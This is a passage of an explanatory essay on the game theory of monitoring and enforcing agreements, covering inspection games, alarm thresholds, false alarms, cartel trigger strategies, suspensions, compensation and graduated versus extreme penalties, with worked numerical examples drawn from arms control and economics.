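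American officials wanted verification systems that would give unambiguous evidence about Soviet compliance, but O'Neill argues in *Why a Good Verification System Can Give Ambiguous Evidence* that a system can deter better and give fewer false alarms, yet leave more doubt about whether the other side cheated. An alarm from a more reliable system is easier to trust, but the inspector also has more reason to think that the other side wouldn't have dared to cheat.

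A formula in Avenhaus's paper makes it possible to see how far these effects offset each other. In his version of the game inspections cost nothing in themselves, but a false alarm is costly to both sides. The equilibrium odds of compliance against breach are then

(extra loss from missing a breach ÷ cost of a false alarm) × p/q.

If a missed breach leaves B 10 worse off than a caught one, a false alarm leaves B 5 worse off and p/q is 10, the odds are 20 to 1 that A complies, so A breaches about 5 per cent of the time. With a p/q of 40, A breaches a little over 1 per cent of the time. But when an alarm sounds, the odds of guilt are 5 to 10 in both cases, or one chance in three, because the fall in cheating exactly offsets the gain in reliability. This result is specific to this model, in which B can't commit itself in advance, but it suggests that a punisher who insists on near-certainty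 before acting could wait indefinitely, however good the equipment.

### Where to set the alarm, and how soon it must sound

A monitor usually produces a reading, and someone has to decide how high it must be to count as an alarm. In statistics, this is a hypothesis test. In their survey *Inspection games*, Avenhaus, Von Stengel and Zamir (2002) treat it as a game because the inspected party can manipulate the data to hide a breach.

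In this example, the cap is 100 units, a party either produces exactly 100 or cheats and produces 120, and the meter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 10. The table shows the results at four alarm thresholds. It assumes a 2 per cent chance of breach before the alarm and uses the previous section's formula for the smallest penalty that deters a gain of 2.

| Alarm above | Detection rate p | False alarm rate q | Chance of guilt after an alarm | Smallest penalty that deters |
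|---|---|---|---|---|
| 110 | 0.84 | 0.16 | 10% | 2.9 |
| 115 | 0.69 | 0.07 | 17% | 3.2 |
| 120 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 31% | 4.2 |
| 125 | 0.31 | 0.006 | 50% | 6.6 |

A higher threshold spares the innocent and makes each alarm more convincing, but it lets more breaches through, so the penalty has to be heavier. Avenhaus, who draws here on *Compliance Quantified*, the book he published with Morton Canty in 1996, lets the inspector announce a false alarm rate in advance. The best choice is the lowest rate that still makes compliance worthwhile for the other side, since any further sensitivity only produces more false accusations. If the heaviest penalty B can impose is 4.2, it should set the alarm at 120. (A clever cheat would then produce 110 units instead, and set off the alarm only 16 per cent of the time.)

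The date of detection matters too. Avenhaus and Krieger (2020), in *Inspection Games over Time*, quote the IAEA's aim of deterring states "by the risk of early detection". Suppose that a thorough inspection at the end of each year is certain to find any breach, that a breach earns A 10 a year until B discovers it, and that the penalty is 6. The annual inspection alone doesn't deter A, because cheating from January still leaves A with a net gain of 4.

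In Avenhaus's model of this problem, B can add one interim inspection, which A sees when it happens. If the inspection never misses a breach, B should hold it at mid-year. A can then cheat for six months at most and earn 5, which is less than the penalty. If the inspection misses half of all breaches, B should hold it a third of the way through the year. Even then, A cheats, because it expects to earn about 6.7 whether it cheats from the start or waits until the inspectors have left.

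Secrecy lowers the penalty the inspector needs here. With a perfect interim inspection that A can observe, the penalty must be at least 5. If B picks the date at random and A can't tell whether the inspection has taken place, a penalty of about 3.7 is enough.

Some agreements require breaches to be detected within a fixed period, which *Timely inspection and deterrence* calls the "critical time". Inspectors who sometimes miss breaches can't guarantee detection within that period by visiting more often. If each visit independently has a 50% chance of missing a breach, three visits before the deadline still leave a one-in-eight chance that it goes unnoticed.

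### Monitoring that reveals too much

This suggests that the parties should want the best monitoring they can get, but inspectors who search a military base for banned missiles may also learn how to attack it. In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that this risk is the main obstacle to limiting arms.

They model a bargain between a state that may arm in secret and a state that monitors it and can respond by arming or going to war. The arming state will cheat unless the chance of detection is high enough, so the agreement needs a minimum level of transparency. But if inspections reveal too much, the monitoring state will prefer to use what it has learned to attack, so the arming state's security also requires a maximum level. No agreement is possible if the minimum is above the maximum. In the worked example, A complies if a breach has at least a one in four chance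 of detection. If inspections with only a one in five chance of detecting a breach already showed B how to win a war with few losses, no inspection rate would suit both sides.

Coe and Vaynman find that without this conflict, the two states can always reach an agreement, however tempting cheating is, because a state with no other secrets can open itself up until cheating could not succeed. In their model, monitors can miss breaches but never raise false alarms. If they did raise false alarms, a compliant state might have to open up further to show that it had complied, which would make agreement harder.

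The severity of the problem depends on what the agreement limits. Coe and Vaynman compare a ban on producing the material for nuclear bombs with a ban on turning that material into weapons. Production is slow and takes place in a few large plants. Weapons work is quick, could take place at many military bases and can pass for tests of conventional explosives, so inspectors would have to see far more. They would also have to see far more to verify limits on anything with close civilian counterparts, such as AI chips.

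Coe and Vaynman's first historical case is Iraq, which had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996 but continued to obstruct the most intrusive inspections. They argue that Saddam Hussein's government expected the United States to use the inspections to help overthrow it. Between the world wars, the great powers managed to limit large warships, which spies could track, but not armies or air forces, which would have required inspectors. Most Cold War agreements likewise covered weapons that each side could monitor from outside. The arms races in these three settings account for almost 40 per cent of the world's military spending over two centuries, but that figure doesn't measure how much the fear of inspections contributed to them.

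The main reply is that agreement on limits and verification depends first on politics. Perry World House's *Obstacles to Renewed Arms Control Negotiations* argues that both sides must be open to a deal in principle before anyone can seriously consider how to enforce it. A study of verification published by SIPRI, the Stockholm peace research institute, similarly predicts that attitudes to verification will follow political shifts elsewhere. *The Purposes of Arms Control* (2018) maintains that successful treaties have served the parties' search for advantage as well as stability. If so, a state may refuse a limit because it expects to win the arms race.

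Coe and Vaynman answer that domestic opponents are hard to satisfy because the inspections that would reassure them are too dangerous for the other side to accept. They add that even a state bent on superiority should prefer to get it cheaply, through an agreement. Their explanation is hard to test, because a government that doesn't want an agreement can always give espionage as its reason. They find that the perceived danger of inspections fell from severe to mild between two rounds of talks on intermediate-range nuclear missiles, but better political relations could account for part of that change. Iraq seems stronger evidence for their view, since it suffered heavily for obstructing inspectors when it had no banned weapons to hide. But a weak state may also turn inspectors away because it wants its enemies to believe that it has such weapons, a form of deliberate ambiguity that Baliga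 and Sjöström studied.

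## Repeated agreements with false alarms: how hard to punish and for how long

Even a monitoring system that both sides accept will give false alarms, and the parties to a lasting agreement need a rule for responding to them year after year. Economists worked out much of the theory by studying cartels, groups of firms that agree to limit their output to keep prices high. Courts generally won't enforce such an agreement, so a cartel, like a group of sovereign states, has to police itself.

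Green and Porter (1984), in *Noncooperative Collusion under Imperfect Price Information*, model a cartel whose members can't observe each other's output. They see only the market price, which falls when a member overproduces but also when demand is weak. Each firm produces its restricted share as long as the price stays above an agreed trigger price. If the price drops below it, every firm switches for a fixed number of periods to the output that is best for it given what the others produce, and all of their profits fall. Then they return to their restricted shares.

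A firm that overproduces earns more immediately but makes a price war more likely. With a suitable trigger price and a long enough price war, the risk outweighs the gain and no firm overproduces. But weak demand still sets off price wars from time to time, and each one punishes firms that have all kept the agreement.

### Why punish when nobody has cheated

The firms in the model know that nobody has cheated, because each can work out that the others had no reason to overproduce. They can therefore attribute a low price only to weak demand. Green and Porter ask why the firms don't ignore the low price and carry on as before.

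Firms start a price war after a low price, even when they are sure that none of them overproduced, partly because no firm can gain by staying out of the war on its own, just as neither party to the prisoner's dilemma gains by complying alone. The more important reason is that the threat of a price war keeps firms from overproducing in good periods. If they ignored low prices, overproducing would carry no risk, so they would all start doing it and could no longer be sure that a low price was a false alarm.

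The parties' ability to renegotiate weakens this reasoning. After a false alarm, both would be better off agreeing to overlook it just this once, and two governments can always meet to discuss it. If each expects them to agree, the threat of punishment won't deter either one. The equilibrium doesn't prevent this, because it only ensures that neither party gains by changing its conduct alone. But real governments are rarely certain that an alarm is false, which gives them another reason to respond.

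Green and Porter also show that price wars can be a regular feature of a working cartel. Economists had usually taken a sharp fall in prices followed by a sharp recovery as a sign that a cartel had collapsed and re-formed, or that established firms were fighting off a newcomer. Green and Porter describe a hypothetical industry in which a price war has a 2.5 per cent chance of starting in any normal week and lasts ten weeks, so that the firms spend about a fifth of their time punishing each other. They report that Porter's estimates for their main example, American rail freight in the 1880s, were about the same. They call this presumptive evidence and concede that their assumptions are quite restrictive. A treaty that the parties occasionally suspend may likewise be working as intended, although real cheating could produce the same pattern.

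### The best result with one shared alarm

To find the best punishment, it helps to summarize the whole future in a single number. Abreu, Pearce and Stacchetti (1986), in *Optimal cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring*, used this approach to reduce Green and Porter's repeated game to a family of one-period games. (They found that the best symmetric schemes need only two levels of output, which is an early sign that optimal punishments can be extreme.)

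Let c be the payoff from mutual compliance. In the same prisoner's dilemma as before, c is 3 and the gain from cheating, g, is 2. Both parties hear the same alarm, and it doesn't show who cheated. Let v be a party's average payoff per period under the agreement, with later periods discounted as before. Steady compliance without alarms, which earlier had a total value of 30 at δ = 0.9, has an average value of 3. Let L be the amount by which an alarm lowers the average payoff from the next period on.

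The current period has a weight of 1 − δ in the average and the future has a weight of δ, so

v = (1 − δ)c + δ(v − qL).

A party that cheats gains g now and raises the probability of an alarm from q to p. It prefers to comply if

(1 − δ)g ≤ δ(p − q)L.

False alarms make every unit of L costly, so the parties should choose the smallest L that meets this condition:

L = (1 − δ)g / [δ(p − q)].

This is the earlier minimum penalty g/(p − q), expressed as an average and raised slightly because the penalty starts one period late. Putting it into the first equation gives

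v = c − g/(p/q − 1).

Wolitzky (2024) derives the same result in different notation in *Lectures 5—6*, slides for a course at MIT. The amount subtracted from c is the expected loss of a compliant party in the one-period calculation. Here both parties bear it, because the alarm doesn't identify a culprit.

With p = 0.5, q = 0.05 and δ = 0.9, v is about 2.78 and the needed loss L is about 0.49. The parties can easily arrange this loss, because they would lose 2.78 − 1 = 1.78 in a complete breakdown.

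If q is 0.2, the formula gives a v of 1.67 and a needed loss of 0.74. But the agreement is only 0.67 better than no agreement, so even the threat of permanent breakdown after every alarm doesn't deter violations. The likelihood ratio of 2.5 passes the earlier test, which required at least 2 for the agreement to be worth having, but compliance also requires that the parties have enough future value to lose.

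More patience would rescue this agreement. At any δ above about 0.91, the needed loss is small enough for the parties to get 1.67. Patience beyond that doesn't help, because δ doesn't appear in the formula for v. Pearce, Abreu and Stacchetti (1990) prove in *Toward a Theory of Discounted Repeated Games with Imperfect Monitoring* that, in general, the range of average payoffs the parties can sustain grows with the discount factor. But the best payoff from treating both parties alike after each alarm soon stops rising. Wolitzky explains that patient parties can break off cooperation less often, but they then lose more from each break. Only a better likelihood ratio or a smaller temptation to cheat reduces the loss.

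The parties can reduce the temptation by agreeing to a looser limit. Green and Porter cite an earlier result of Porter's, that the most profitable cartel of this kind gives up some profit in normal times so that its price wars can be rarer and shorter. Suppose a looser limit lowers c from 3 to 2.8 and g from 2 to 1.5. With the poor monitor, the needed loss falls to 0.56, v rises to 1.8, and the agreement holds. With the good monitor, the looser limit lowers v from 2.78 to 2.63, so the strict limit is better. A looser limit may therefore be the right choice when monitoring is poor, even if both sides would prefer a stricter one that they could verify.

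### How long a suspension should last

The simplest way to impose the loss is to suspend the agreement. After an alarm, both parties exceed the limit for a fixed number of periods, each getting 1 per period, and then resume compliance. The table shows the effect of the suspension's length with the good monitor, for which the needed loss is 0.49.

| Length of suspension | Average payoff if both comply between suspensions | Loss after an alarm | Deters cheating? |
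|---|---|---|---|
| 3 periods | 2.78 | 0.48 | No |
| 4 periods | 2.73 | 0.60 | Yes |
| 5 periods | 2.69 | 0.69 | Yes |
| 10 periods | 2.55 | 1.01 | Yes |
| Permanent | 2.38 | 1.38 | Yes |

A three-period sanction is almost enough to deter cheating, but a party that calculates its gains will still cheat. A four-period sanction deters it. Longer sanctions prevent no additional breaches and increase the damage from false alarms. Permanent breakdown, for example, leaves each party 0.35 per period worse off than a four-period sanction does. The best sanction is therefore the smallest one that deters cheating.

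The gap between 2.73 and the theoretical best of 2.78 arises because a suspension must last a whole number of periods. The parties could close it with a public lottery that extended a three-period suspension to four periods about one time in eleven. Wolitzky applies the same idea in a "tolerant" grim trigger, in which the parties let most alarms pass and use a public random device to decide when cooperation ends for good. In this example, an alarm would end cooperation about 28 per cent of the time. The expected loss is the same, but governments would probably find a short, certain suspension easier to defend than a lottery over the whole treaty.

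Permanent breakdown does more harm when the parties are more patient, because they care more about the long future after the first false alarm. At δ = 0.99, it gives them an average of only 1.34. Patient parties also need such a severe threat least. At the same δ, a three-period suspension is enough, and it gives them an average of 2.74.

Nobody knows the gain from cheating, g, exactly, and underestimating it does much more harm than overestimating it. If g is really 2.5, four periods of punishment are too few to deter cheating and the agreement fails, but five are enough. If g is really 2, the fifth period lowers each party's payoff by only about 0.04 per period. So negotiators should probably add a small margin to the calculated minimum, as an inspector would when announcing an inspection rate.

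### Reports that come less often

If monitoring is perfect, faster reporting helps the parties in the same way as greater patience. *Information and Timing in Repeated Partnerships* (Pearce, Abreu and Milgrom, 1991) shows that this is not true when monitoring is imperfect. Holding evidence back for a while can reduce the damage from false alarms, because one threat then deters cheating in several periods.

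Suppose a monitoring agency publishes its results every two periods and the parties punish only if it recorded an alarm in both. A party that cheats once raises the probability of punishment from 0.25 per cent (0.05 × 0.05) to 2.5 per cent (0.5 × 0.05). The ratio is still 10, but the parties now bear the expected loss from wrongful punishment once every two periods. At δ = 0.99, the average loss falls from 0.22 to 0.11, so each party gets 2.89. The agency must keep the first result secret, because a party that knew the first period had passed without an alarm could safely cheat in the second.

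The penalty in this scheme has to be about twenty times heavier because the parties impose it so rarely. At δ = 0.9 they have too little to lose, and the scheme fails. The scheme also gives a real cheat more time before anyone responds. The model leaves out this drawback because every breach in it brings the same gain.

The kind of evidence also matters. Wolitzky, drawing on the 1991 article, distinguishes bad news, which arrives more often when somebody cheats, from good news, which arrives more often when everybody complies. Suppose incriminating evidence turns up about five times a year under a breach and once every two years under compliance. It is then about 10 times as likely to turn up under a breach, whether the parties review the evidence weekly or daily. Suppose reassuring evidence turns up ten times a year under compliance and five times under a breach. The probability of seeing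 none on a given day is about 97 per cent if everyone complies and 99 per cent if someone cheats. If the parties punished every day without reassuring evidence, they would punish almost every day, so they need to let this evidence accumulate before judging it.

### Compensating the victim

A suspension hurts the victim of a breach as much as the violator. If the evidence shows who cheated, the parties can transfer value from the suspect to the victim instead of destroying it.

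Suppose that A and B each have a separate monitor, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05 as before. A party whose alarm sounds pays the other a little over 4.4, the smallest penalty that deters in the one-period calculation. A compliant party expects to pay 0.22 per period because of false alarms, but it also expects to receive 0.22 from false alarms against the other party. Each party therefore gets an average of 3 instead of 2.78. If a party refuses to pay, cooperation ends for good. At δ = 0.9, future cooperation is worth 18 more than breakdown, so paying is much better than refusing.

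Wolitzky uses payments of this kind in his example. They work even with the monitor that was too poor for the shared alarm to work. At q = 0.2 the payment rises to 6.7, still far below 18, and each party again gets 3 on average.

Levine, Fudenberg and Maskin (1994), in *The Folk Theorem with Imperfect Public Information*, show when parties can avoid almost all of the loss without using money. Their central condition is that, for any two players, no cheating by one produces the same probabilities of public outcomes as cheating by the other. A single yes-or-no alarm fails this test, because it sounds half the time whether A or B has cheated. Two separate alarms pass it:

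| | No alarm | A's alarm only | B's alarm only | Both alarms |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Both comply** | 90.25% | 4.75% | 4.75% | 0.25% |
| **A cheats** | 47.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% | 2.5% |
| **B cheats** | 47.5% | 2.5% | 47.5% | 2.5% |

In the version that Wolitzky presents, the evidence must make each party's cheating detectable as well as distinguishable from the other's. With two possible actions each, this takes at least three different public outcomes. It must also be possible to make one party better off at the other's expense, which rules out games in which the parties' fortunes always rise and fall together. Each party must get more than it could secure without the agreement, which is 1 in the prisoner's dilemma. And the parties must be patient enough. If these conditions hold, their average payoffs can come as close as they like to 3 each as δ approaches 1. (The original proof of one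 lemma was wrong. Fudenberg, Levine and Maskin, in *Erratum*, supplied a correct proof, and the lemma stands.)

Without money, the parties can transfer value through later conduct. After an alarm against A, for instance, they might let B exceed the limit for a while as A continues to comply. A would lose 3 each period and B would gain only 2, so a large transfer is wasteful. But a small change in average future payoff is enough to deter a very patient party. On a graph of the two parties' payoffs, the agreements just short of the best one can form a region with a smooth edge, and a short enough stretch of that edge is almost straight. The parties can therefore make small transfers with almost no joint loss.

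The theorem doesn't show that any particular pair of governments is patient enough. If the evidence barely distinguishes one culprit from another, the transfers must be large and δ must be extremely close to 1. Compensation also gives each side a reason to want alarms against the other, which strengthens the earlier case for having a neutral body read the instruments.

In Green and Porter's cartel, the firms can't identify a suspect, and even if they could, they would have no way to punish only that firm. Demougin and Fishman's *Efficient budget balancing cartel equilibria with imperfect monitoring* changes both assumptions. Its firms sell different products and can make side payments that add up to zero. Each product has its own price, so the firms see several prices instead of one. Under a technical condition, this gives them enough information to design payments that eliminate the loss.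 For an arms limit, the equivalent improvement would be to measure each party's conduct separately instead of measuring only the total.

### Large groups

Collective punishment works even less well in large groups. Suppose every member has its own monitor, with p = 0.5 and q = 0.05, and the whole group suspends the limit whenever any alarm sounds. If all members comply, a group of two has a false alarm in about 10 per cent of periods and a group of six in 26 per cent. If one of the six cheats, the chance of an alarm rises only to 61 per cent. With the same payoffs as in the two-party game and δ = 0.9, five members can sustain the agreement under this rule but six can't.

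Sugaya and Wolitzky (2026) prove a much more general result in *Repeated Games with Many Players*. They show that when chance affects each member's results independently, collective punishment can sustain cooperation only if patience increases exponentially with the size of the group. A group might, for example, punish everyone when the number of good results falls below some threshold. In a large group, one member's conduct very rarely determines whether the group meets the threshold, so the threat of punishment gives each member little reason to cooperate.

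Individual checks work much better. Sugaya and Wolitzky show that cooperation is possible if the group publicly audits random members often enough, given how patient the members are. Their example is the Federation of Quebec Maple Syrup Producers, a legal cartel of more than 7,000 producers that accounts for over 90 per cent of Canadian production. The federation monitors each member's sales. Violators can have their sugar shacks searched and their syrup impounded, and can eventually lose their farms. Sugaya and Wolitzky doubt that individual producers comply for fear of starting a price war.

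### When each side has its own evidence

The analysis so far has assumed public evidence, but often each side has only its own instruments and spies. A may then mistake B's punishment for an unprovoked breach, as in Myerson's two-round game. Private evidence also raises a problem with B's reasons for punishing at all.

Suppose that A and B each watch the other with a private monitor, the monitors' errors are independent, and both parties intend to comply until they hear an alarm. B then hears one. If the agreement has been working, B knows that A had no reason to cheat, so the alarm is almost certainly false. Because the errors are independent, the probability that A heard an alarm in the same period is still only 5 per cent, so B expects A to go on complying. B therefore still prefers to comply, as it did before the alarm. But if B ignores its alarms for this reason, A can cheat without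 being punished.

A public alarm avoids this problem because each side then expects the other to suspend compliance, as in the two-round game. Wolitzky explains more formally that parties with different private information hold different beliefs about what has happened, so their plans for the rest of the game may no longer be best responses to each other. The method of summarizing the future in one number then fails too. Game theorists have ways to sustain cooperation when evidence is private, but they are more complicated than a trigger and a fixed suspension.

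The problem is less serious when the two sides' evidence tends to agree. If an earthquake near a test site shows up on both countries' seismometers, each can expect the other to have noticed it, even if neither publishes the data. Sharing private readings can also help, but a party may lie about its reading to avoid punishment or get compensation.

A public finding by an outside body deals with both difficulties if the parties trust the body and respond only to its findings. Harrington and Skrzypacz (2007) study cartels in which prices are secret but each firm's sales are public. Some real cartels have hired an international accounting firm to audit their members' sales reports. For an arms limit, an inspectorate that published each finding to all parties at the same time would serve the same purpose. A government with private evidence could submit it to the inspectorate, but would have to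 wait for a published finding before suspending its own compliance.

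## How penalties should grow with the size of a breach

The calculations so far have treated a breach as a single act with a fixed gain. But a party that breaks a limit also chooses how far to exceed it, and a tenfold overrun is usually more valuable and easier to detect than an overrun of 10 per cent. The penalties for different sizes of breach therefore affect both whether a party cheats and by how much.

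Most of the theory comes from the economics of crime. Becker (1968), in *Crime and Punishment*, assumes that offenders weigh their expected gain against the probability and severity of punishment. Catching offenders takes police and courts, while a large fine costs little more to collect than a small one. If offenders care only about the average outcome, a society can save money by catching fewer of them and fining those it catches more heavily. The cheapest policy in the model combines a probability of punishment close to zero with an enormous fine. Becker suggests that this saving helps explain why English-speaking countries in the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries tended to punish severely but convict rarely.

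In *The Optimum Enforcement of Laws*, Stigler (1974) objected to giving every offence the heaviest penalty available, because a thief who will lose his hand for taking $5 may as well take $5,000. Heavy penalties for small offences remove marginal deterrence, the incentive to commit a smaller offence rather than a larger one. Stigler argued that the expected penalty (the penalty multiplied by the probability of receiving it) should rise with the expected gain, so that a larger offence never brings a larger net gain. Part of that rise can come from the probability, because the police try harder to solve serious crimes.

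### Three breaches of the same limit

Suppose a party can exceed a limit slightly, threefold or tenfold. The table gives an invented gain and detection rate for each size of breach. If there are no false alarms, the smallest penalty that deters a breach is the gain divided by the detection rate. The last two columns show a party's expected gain, after penalties, if every breach carries the same penalty.

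| Output as a multiple of the limit | Gain | Detection rate | Smallest penalty that deters | Net gain, flat penalty of 7.5 | Net gain, flat penalty of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 10 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 3 | 3 | 0.4 | 7.5 | 0 | −1 |
| 10 | 8 | 0.8 | 10 | 2 | 0 |

The penalties in the fourth column don't rise steadily with the size of the breach. A threefold breach is three times as profitable as a slight one but four times as easy to detect, so a lighter penalty deters it. The slight breach needs as heavy a penalty as the tenfold one because it is hard to detect. This agrees with Jeremy Bentham's rule that punishment should be more severe where it is less certain. Becker points out that the rule holds when the detection rate is fixed. If a society can choose both the detection rate and the penalty, graver offences often warrant a higher probability of punishment as well as a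 heavier one.

A flat penalty of 7.5 is just enough to deter the threefold breach, but it makes the tenfold breach the most profitable choice, because the gain nearly triples between the two sizes while the detection rate only doubles. A flat penalty of 10 deters all three breaches, so in this example the parties don't need a graduated schedule if they know what each breach is worth.

Those who set the penalties may not know how much each party gains from a breach. Suppose one party gains twice as much as the table shows from every breach, perhaps because it expects a war. With a flat penalty of 10, its net gains are 1, 2 and 8, from the smallest breach to the largest, so it chooses the tenfold breach. If the penalties are 10, 13 and 20 instead, its net gains are 1, 0.8 and 0, so it exceeds the limit by only 10 per cent. A party with ordinary gains still complies.

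However, a flat penalty of 20 would deter even this party from breaches of any size. The case for graduated penalties therefore depends on having a reason not to impose the heaviest penalty for every breach.

Economists haven't found a general rule that more harmful acts should carry heavier penalties. *A Note on Optimal Deterrence When Individuals Choose Among Harmful Acts* (1992) concludes that when people choose among several harmful acts, sanctions may need to rise more steeply with harm, to steer those who will offend anyway towards the less harmful ones. This assumes that every act is equally likely to be detected. If the authorities can target each act separately, the best sanctions are all equal. Shavell's *Specific Versus General Enforcement of Law* similarly finds that, under wide assumptions, extreme sanctions are best for every act when all enforcement targets particular acts.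 It contrasts this with enforcement by a police officer on patrol, who may catch many kinds of offender. *Criminal Choice, Nonmonetary Sanctions, and Marginal Deterrence* compares two models and reports that neither, in its most general form, implies heavier sanctions for more harmful acts.

Monitoring of an arms limit probably falls between these cases. An inspector who visits a missile base may notice an overrun of any size, but a satellite used to look for new construction will detect only large ones.

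### Small overruns and tolerance bands

False alarms cause the most trouble near the limit, where a compliant party and a slight violator look much the same. Suppose the smallest breach gains a party 1 per period and sets off the alarm in 10 per cent of periods. Without false alarms, a penalty of 1/0.1 = 10 would offset the gain. If the alarm also sounds in 5 per cent of periods when the party complies, the penalty must double to 1/(0.1 − 0.05) = 20. A compliant party then expects to lose 0.05 × 20 = 1 per period, as much as it would gain from the breach. Stigler makes the same point about criminal courts, where convicting innocent people encourages crime because it reduces the extra risk of committing one.

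The schedule now also sets the penalty for a 10 per cent overrun at twice what is needed for a tenfold one, which is rather strange and exposes the parties to wrongful punishment.

One alternative is a *tolerance band*, a range just above the limit in which the parties don't punish. Mookherjee and Png's *Marginal Deterrence in Enforcement of Law* (1994) provides some support for this. In their model, people choose how much of a harmful activity to do, and the authorities monitor every level at the same rate but can vary prosecution and punishment by level. The best policy legalizes a range of very minor acts. For less harmful acts, each additional unit of harm should raise the expected penalty by less than one unit. For more harmful acts, the expected penalty may rise faster or slower than the harm, depending on how the cost of monitoring compares with the costs of prosecution and punishment.

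In the three-size example, whether a band is worthwhile depends on how much a small overrun hurts the other side. If two parties punish small overruns and both comply, each loses 1 per period to false alarms, assuming that penalties destroy value and don't compensate anyone. If they tolerate overruns of 10 per cent, each will presumably use the whole band. Each then gains 1 from its own overrun and loses, say, 1.5 from the other's, for a net loss of 0.5 compared with perfect compliance and no false alarms. The band is better than punishment as long as each party loses less than 2 from the other's overrun.

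Negotiators who expect this and want output to stay at about 100 units can set the limit at 91 and tolerate an extra 10 per cent. But a monitor that can't distinguish 100 units from 110 probably can't distinguish 110 from 120 either, so the same difficulty arises at the top of the tolerated range. The allowance under the nuclear test treaty avoided some of this difficulty by covering only rare, unintentional overruns.

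The parties can also answer a small alarm with an extra inspection. Suppose these inspections confirm 90 per cent of real breaches and wrongly confirm 5 per cent of false alarms, and the parties punish only confirmed breaches. The probability of punishment falls from 0.1 to 0.09 for a party that commits the small breach, and from 0.05 to 0.0025 for a compliant one. The penalty needed to deter the small breach falls from 20 to about 11.4, and a compliant party's expected loss falls from 1 to about 0.03. But a compliant party must accept an extra inspection in one period out of twenty.

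A follow-up inspection helps only if it uses different evidence from the first, because inspectors who reread a faulty meter will repeat its error. The extra visits may also reveal military secrets, the danger that Coe and Vaynman emphasize. But a slight overrun does little damage while the inspectors work, so when a reading is near the limit, the parties can usually wait for a more reliable one.

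In the model of Rasmusen (1995), heavier penalties make careful checking by the court more valuable because they increase the harm from each false conviction. The parties should therefore want stronger evidence before imposing a penalty of 20 than before imposing a penalty of 2. Domestic regulators have a similar choice of responses. Garvie and Keeler (1994) describe how enforcers of the US Federal Water Pollution Control Act have discretion to choose among negotiation, administrative action, and civil and criminal prosecution.

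### A theorem in favour of extreme punishments

The main theoretical challenge to graduated penalties comes from work on repeated games. In 1990, Pearce and colleagues proved that parties to a self-enforcing agreement can do as well as possible without using moderate punishments.

The method, which the previous section used in a simple form, links each public signal to a promise about the parties' average payoffs from then on. *An algorithm for two-player repeated games with imperfect public monitoring* (2024) explains the test that a set of payoffs must pass. Supporting a payoff requires an action for each party and a promise for each signal that together leave no party able to gain by acting differently now. The promised payoffs must be ones that the parties can support in the same way. The set of equilibrium payoffs, V, is the largest set that passes this test using only its own members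 as promises.

An *extreme point* of V is a payoff that doesn't lie between two others in the set. The extreme points of a line segment are its ends, and those of a triangle are its corners. According to the theorem, the parties can achieve any payoff in V with promises that are always extreme points. Economists call this the "bang-bang" property. If the parties always receive equal payoffs, V is a line segment, so each signal leads either to the best payoff they can sustain or to the worst.

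In his survey of the field, *Repeated Games*, Pearce, one of the theorem's authors, explains the intuition that punishment is wasteful, so the parties should punish as hard as they can, but only after the few most informative signals. *Bang-bang rewards* (yyasuda, 2005) quotes this explanation.

A meter with three possible readings shows how this works. Suppose a breach is worth 2, and the readings have these probabilities:

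| Reading | If the party complies | If the party breaches |
|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% | 40% |
| Middling | 9% | 30% |
| High | 1% | 30% |

A natural graduated schedule penalizes a high reading twice as much as a middling one. To deter the breach, the penalties must be about 5.1 for a high reading and 2.5 for a middling one, and a compliant party then expects to lose 0.28 per period. Punishing only high readings requires a larger penalty, about 6.9, but reduces the compliant party's expected loss to 0.07. A high reading is 30 times as likely under a breach as under compliance, while a middling one is only about three times as likely, so punishing middling readings deters less relative to the loss it imposes on compliant parties.

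If the heaviest penalty available is 6, imposing it after every high reading doesn't quite deter the breach, so the parties must also punish some middling readings. They could impose a penalty of about 1.2 after every middling reading, or use a public lottery to impose the full 6 after about one in five of them. Both methods deter the breach and have the same expected loss, about 0.17.

Moderate penalties are therefore compatible with the basic theorem, which shows only that the parties can do without moderate penalties. Pearce and colleagues also prove that extreme promises are necessary, but only in efficient equilibria and under further conditions. Pearce notes that this stronger result fails when there are only a few possible signals, as with the meter. Even the basic result then needs a public lottery. The 1990 article also covers only pure strategies, in which the parties choose their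 actions without randomizing.

A penalty can be extreme in the theorem's sense and still be mild. If V has a curved edge, as a disc does, every point on that edge is extreme. The small transfers from suspect to victim in the previous section move the parties a short way along such an edge, so mild, finely graded transfers can satisfy the theorem. The theorem rules out moderate penalties most clearly where one shared alarm leads to equal losses for everyone and the parties can choose only how large those losses are.

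### Reasons to graduate penalties anyway

The theorem already accounts for breaches of several sizes, because its test for a sustainable payoff requires that no alternative action be profitable, whether a slight overrun or a tenfold one. If the penalties deter every size of breach, nobody commits any of them, so marginal deterrence is unnecessary. This is why the flat penalty of 10 worked in the three-size example.

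Inadvertent breaches are a better argument for graduated penalties, but only in some circumstances. In the model, an accidental overrun of 5 per cent can count as a reading that is common even when parties comply. The parties would leave overruns within this tolerance band unpunished and could still use a single heavy penalty above it.

The situation changes if a party can decide what to do after an accidental breach. Suppose inspectors have found an accidental overrun of 10 per cent and the party is certain to pay a penalty of 10. If a tenfold breach carries the same penalty, the party can gain another 7 by going on to that level without adding to its penalty. With a detection rate of 0.8, deterring this requires a penalty for the tenfold breach that is at least 8.75 higher, or 18.75 in all. *Optimal Marginal Deterrence and Incentives for Precaution* studies a similar choice by criminals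 who can take care to keep a basic harm from becoming a worse one, and concludes that the fine for the basic harm should stay below the maximum even when that harm is severe.

The cost of sanctions doesn't by itself favour moderate ones, because the payoffs in the model already include what a punishment costs everyone. It matters more if the cost grows faster than the penalty. Suppose that doubling the penalty quadruples its total cost, as might happen if a small cut in trade affects luxuries and a large one closes factories. With the three-reading meter, the cheapest deterrent is then a penalty of about 0.5 after a middling reading and 6.5 after a high one. This schedule is graduated, but it costs only about 5 per cent less than punishing high readings alone. (It is also consistent with the theorem, since costs that grow in this way give V a curved edge.)

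Becker also argues that very heavy penalties may have larger drawbacks than they appear to, because judges and juries may refuse to convict. *The Optimal Probability and Magnitude of Fines* (1989) adds that when a society can't afford to deter everyone, those who still offend bear the risk of a fine, and this risk counts as a loss too. Spending more on enforcement can then be worthwhile because fewer people take the risk.

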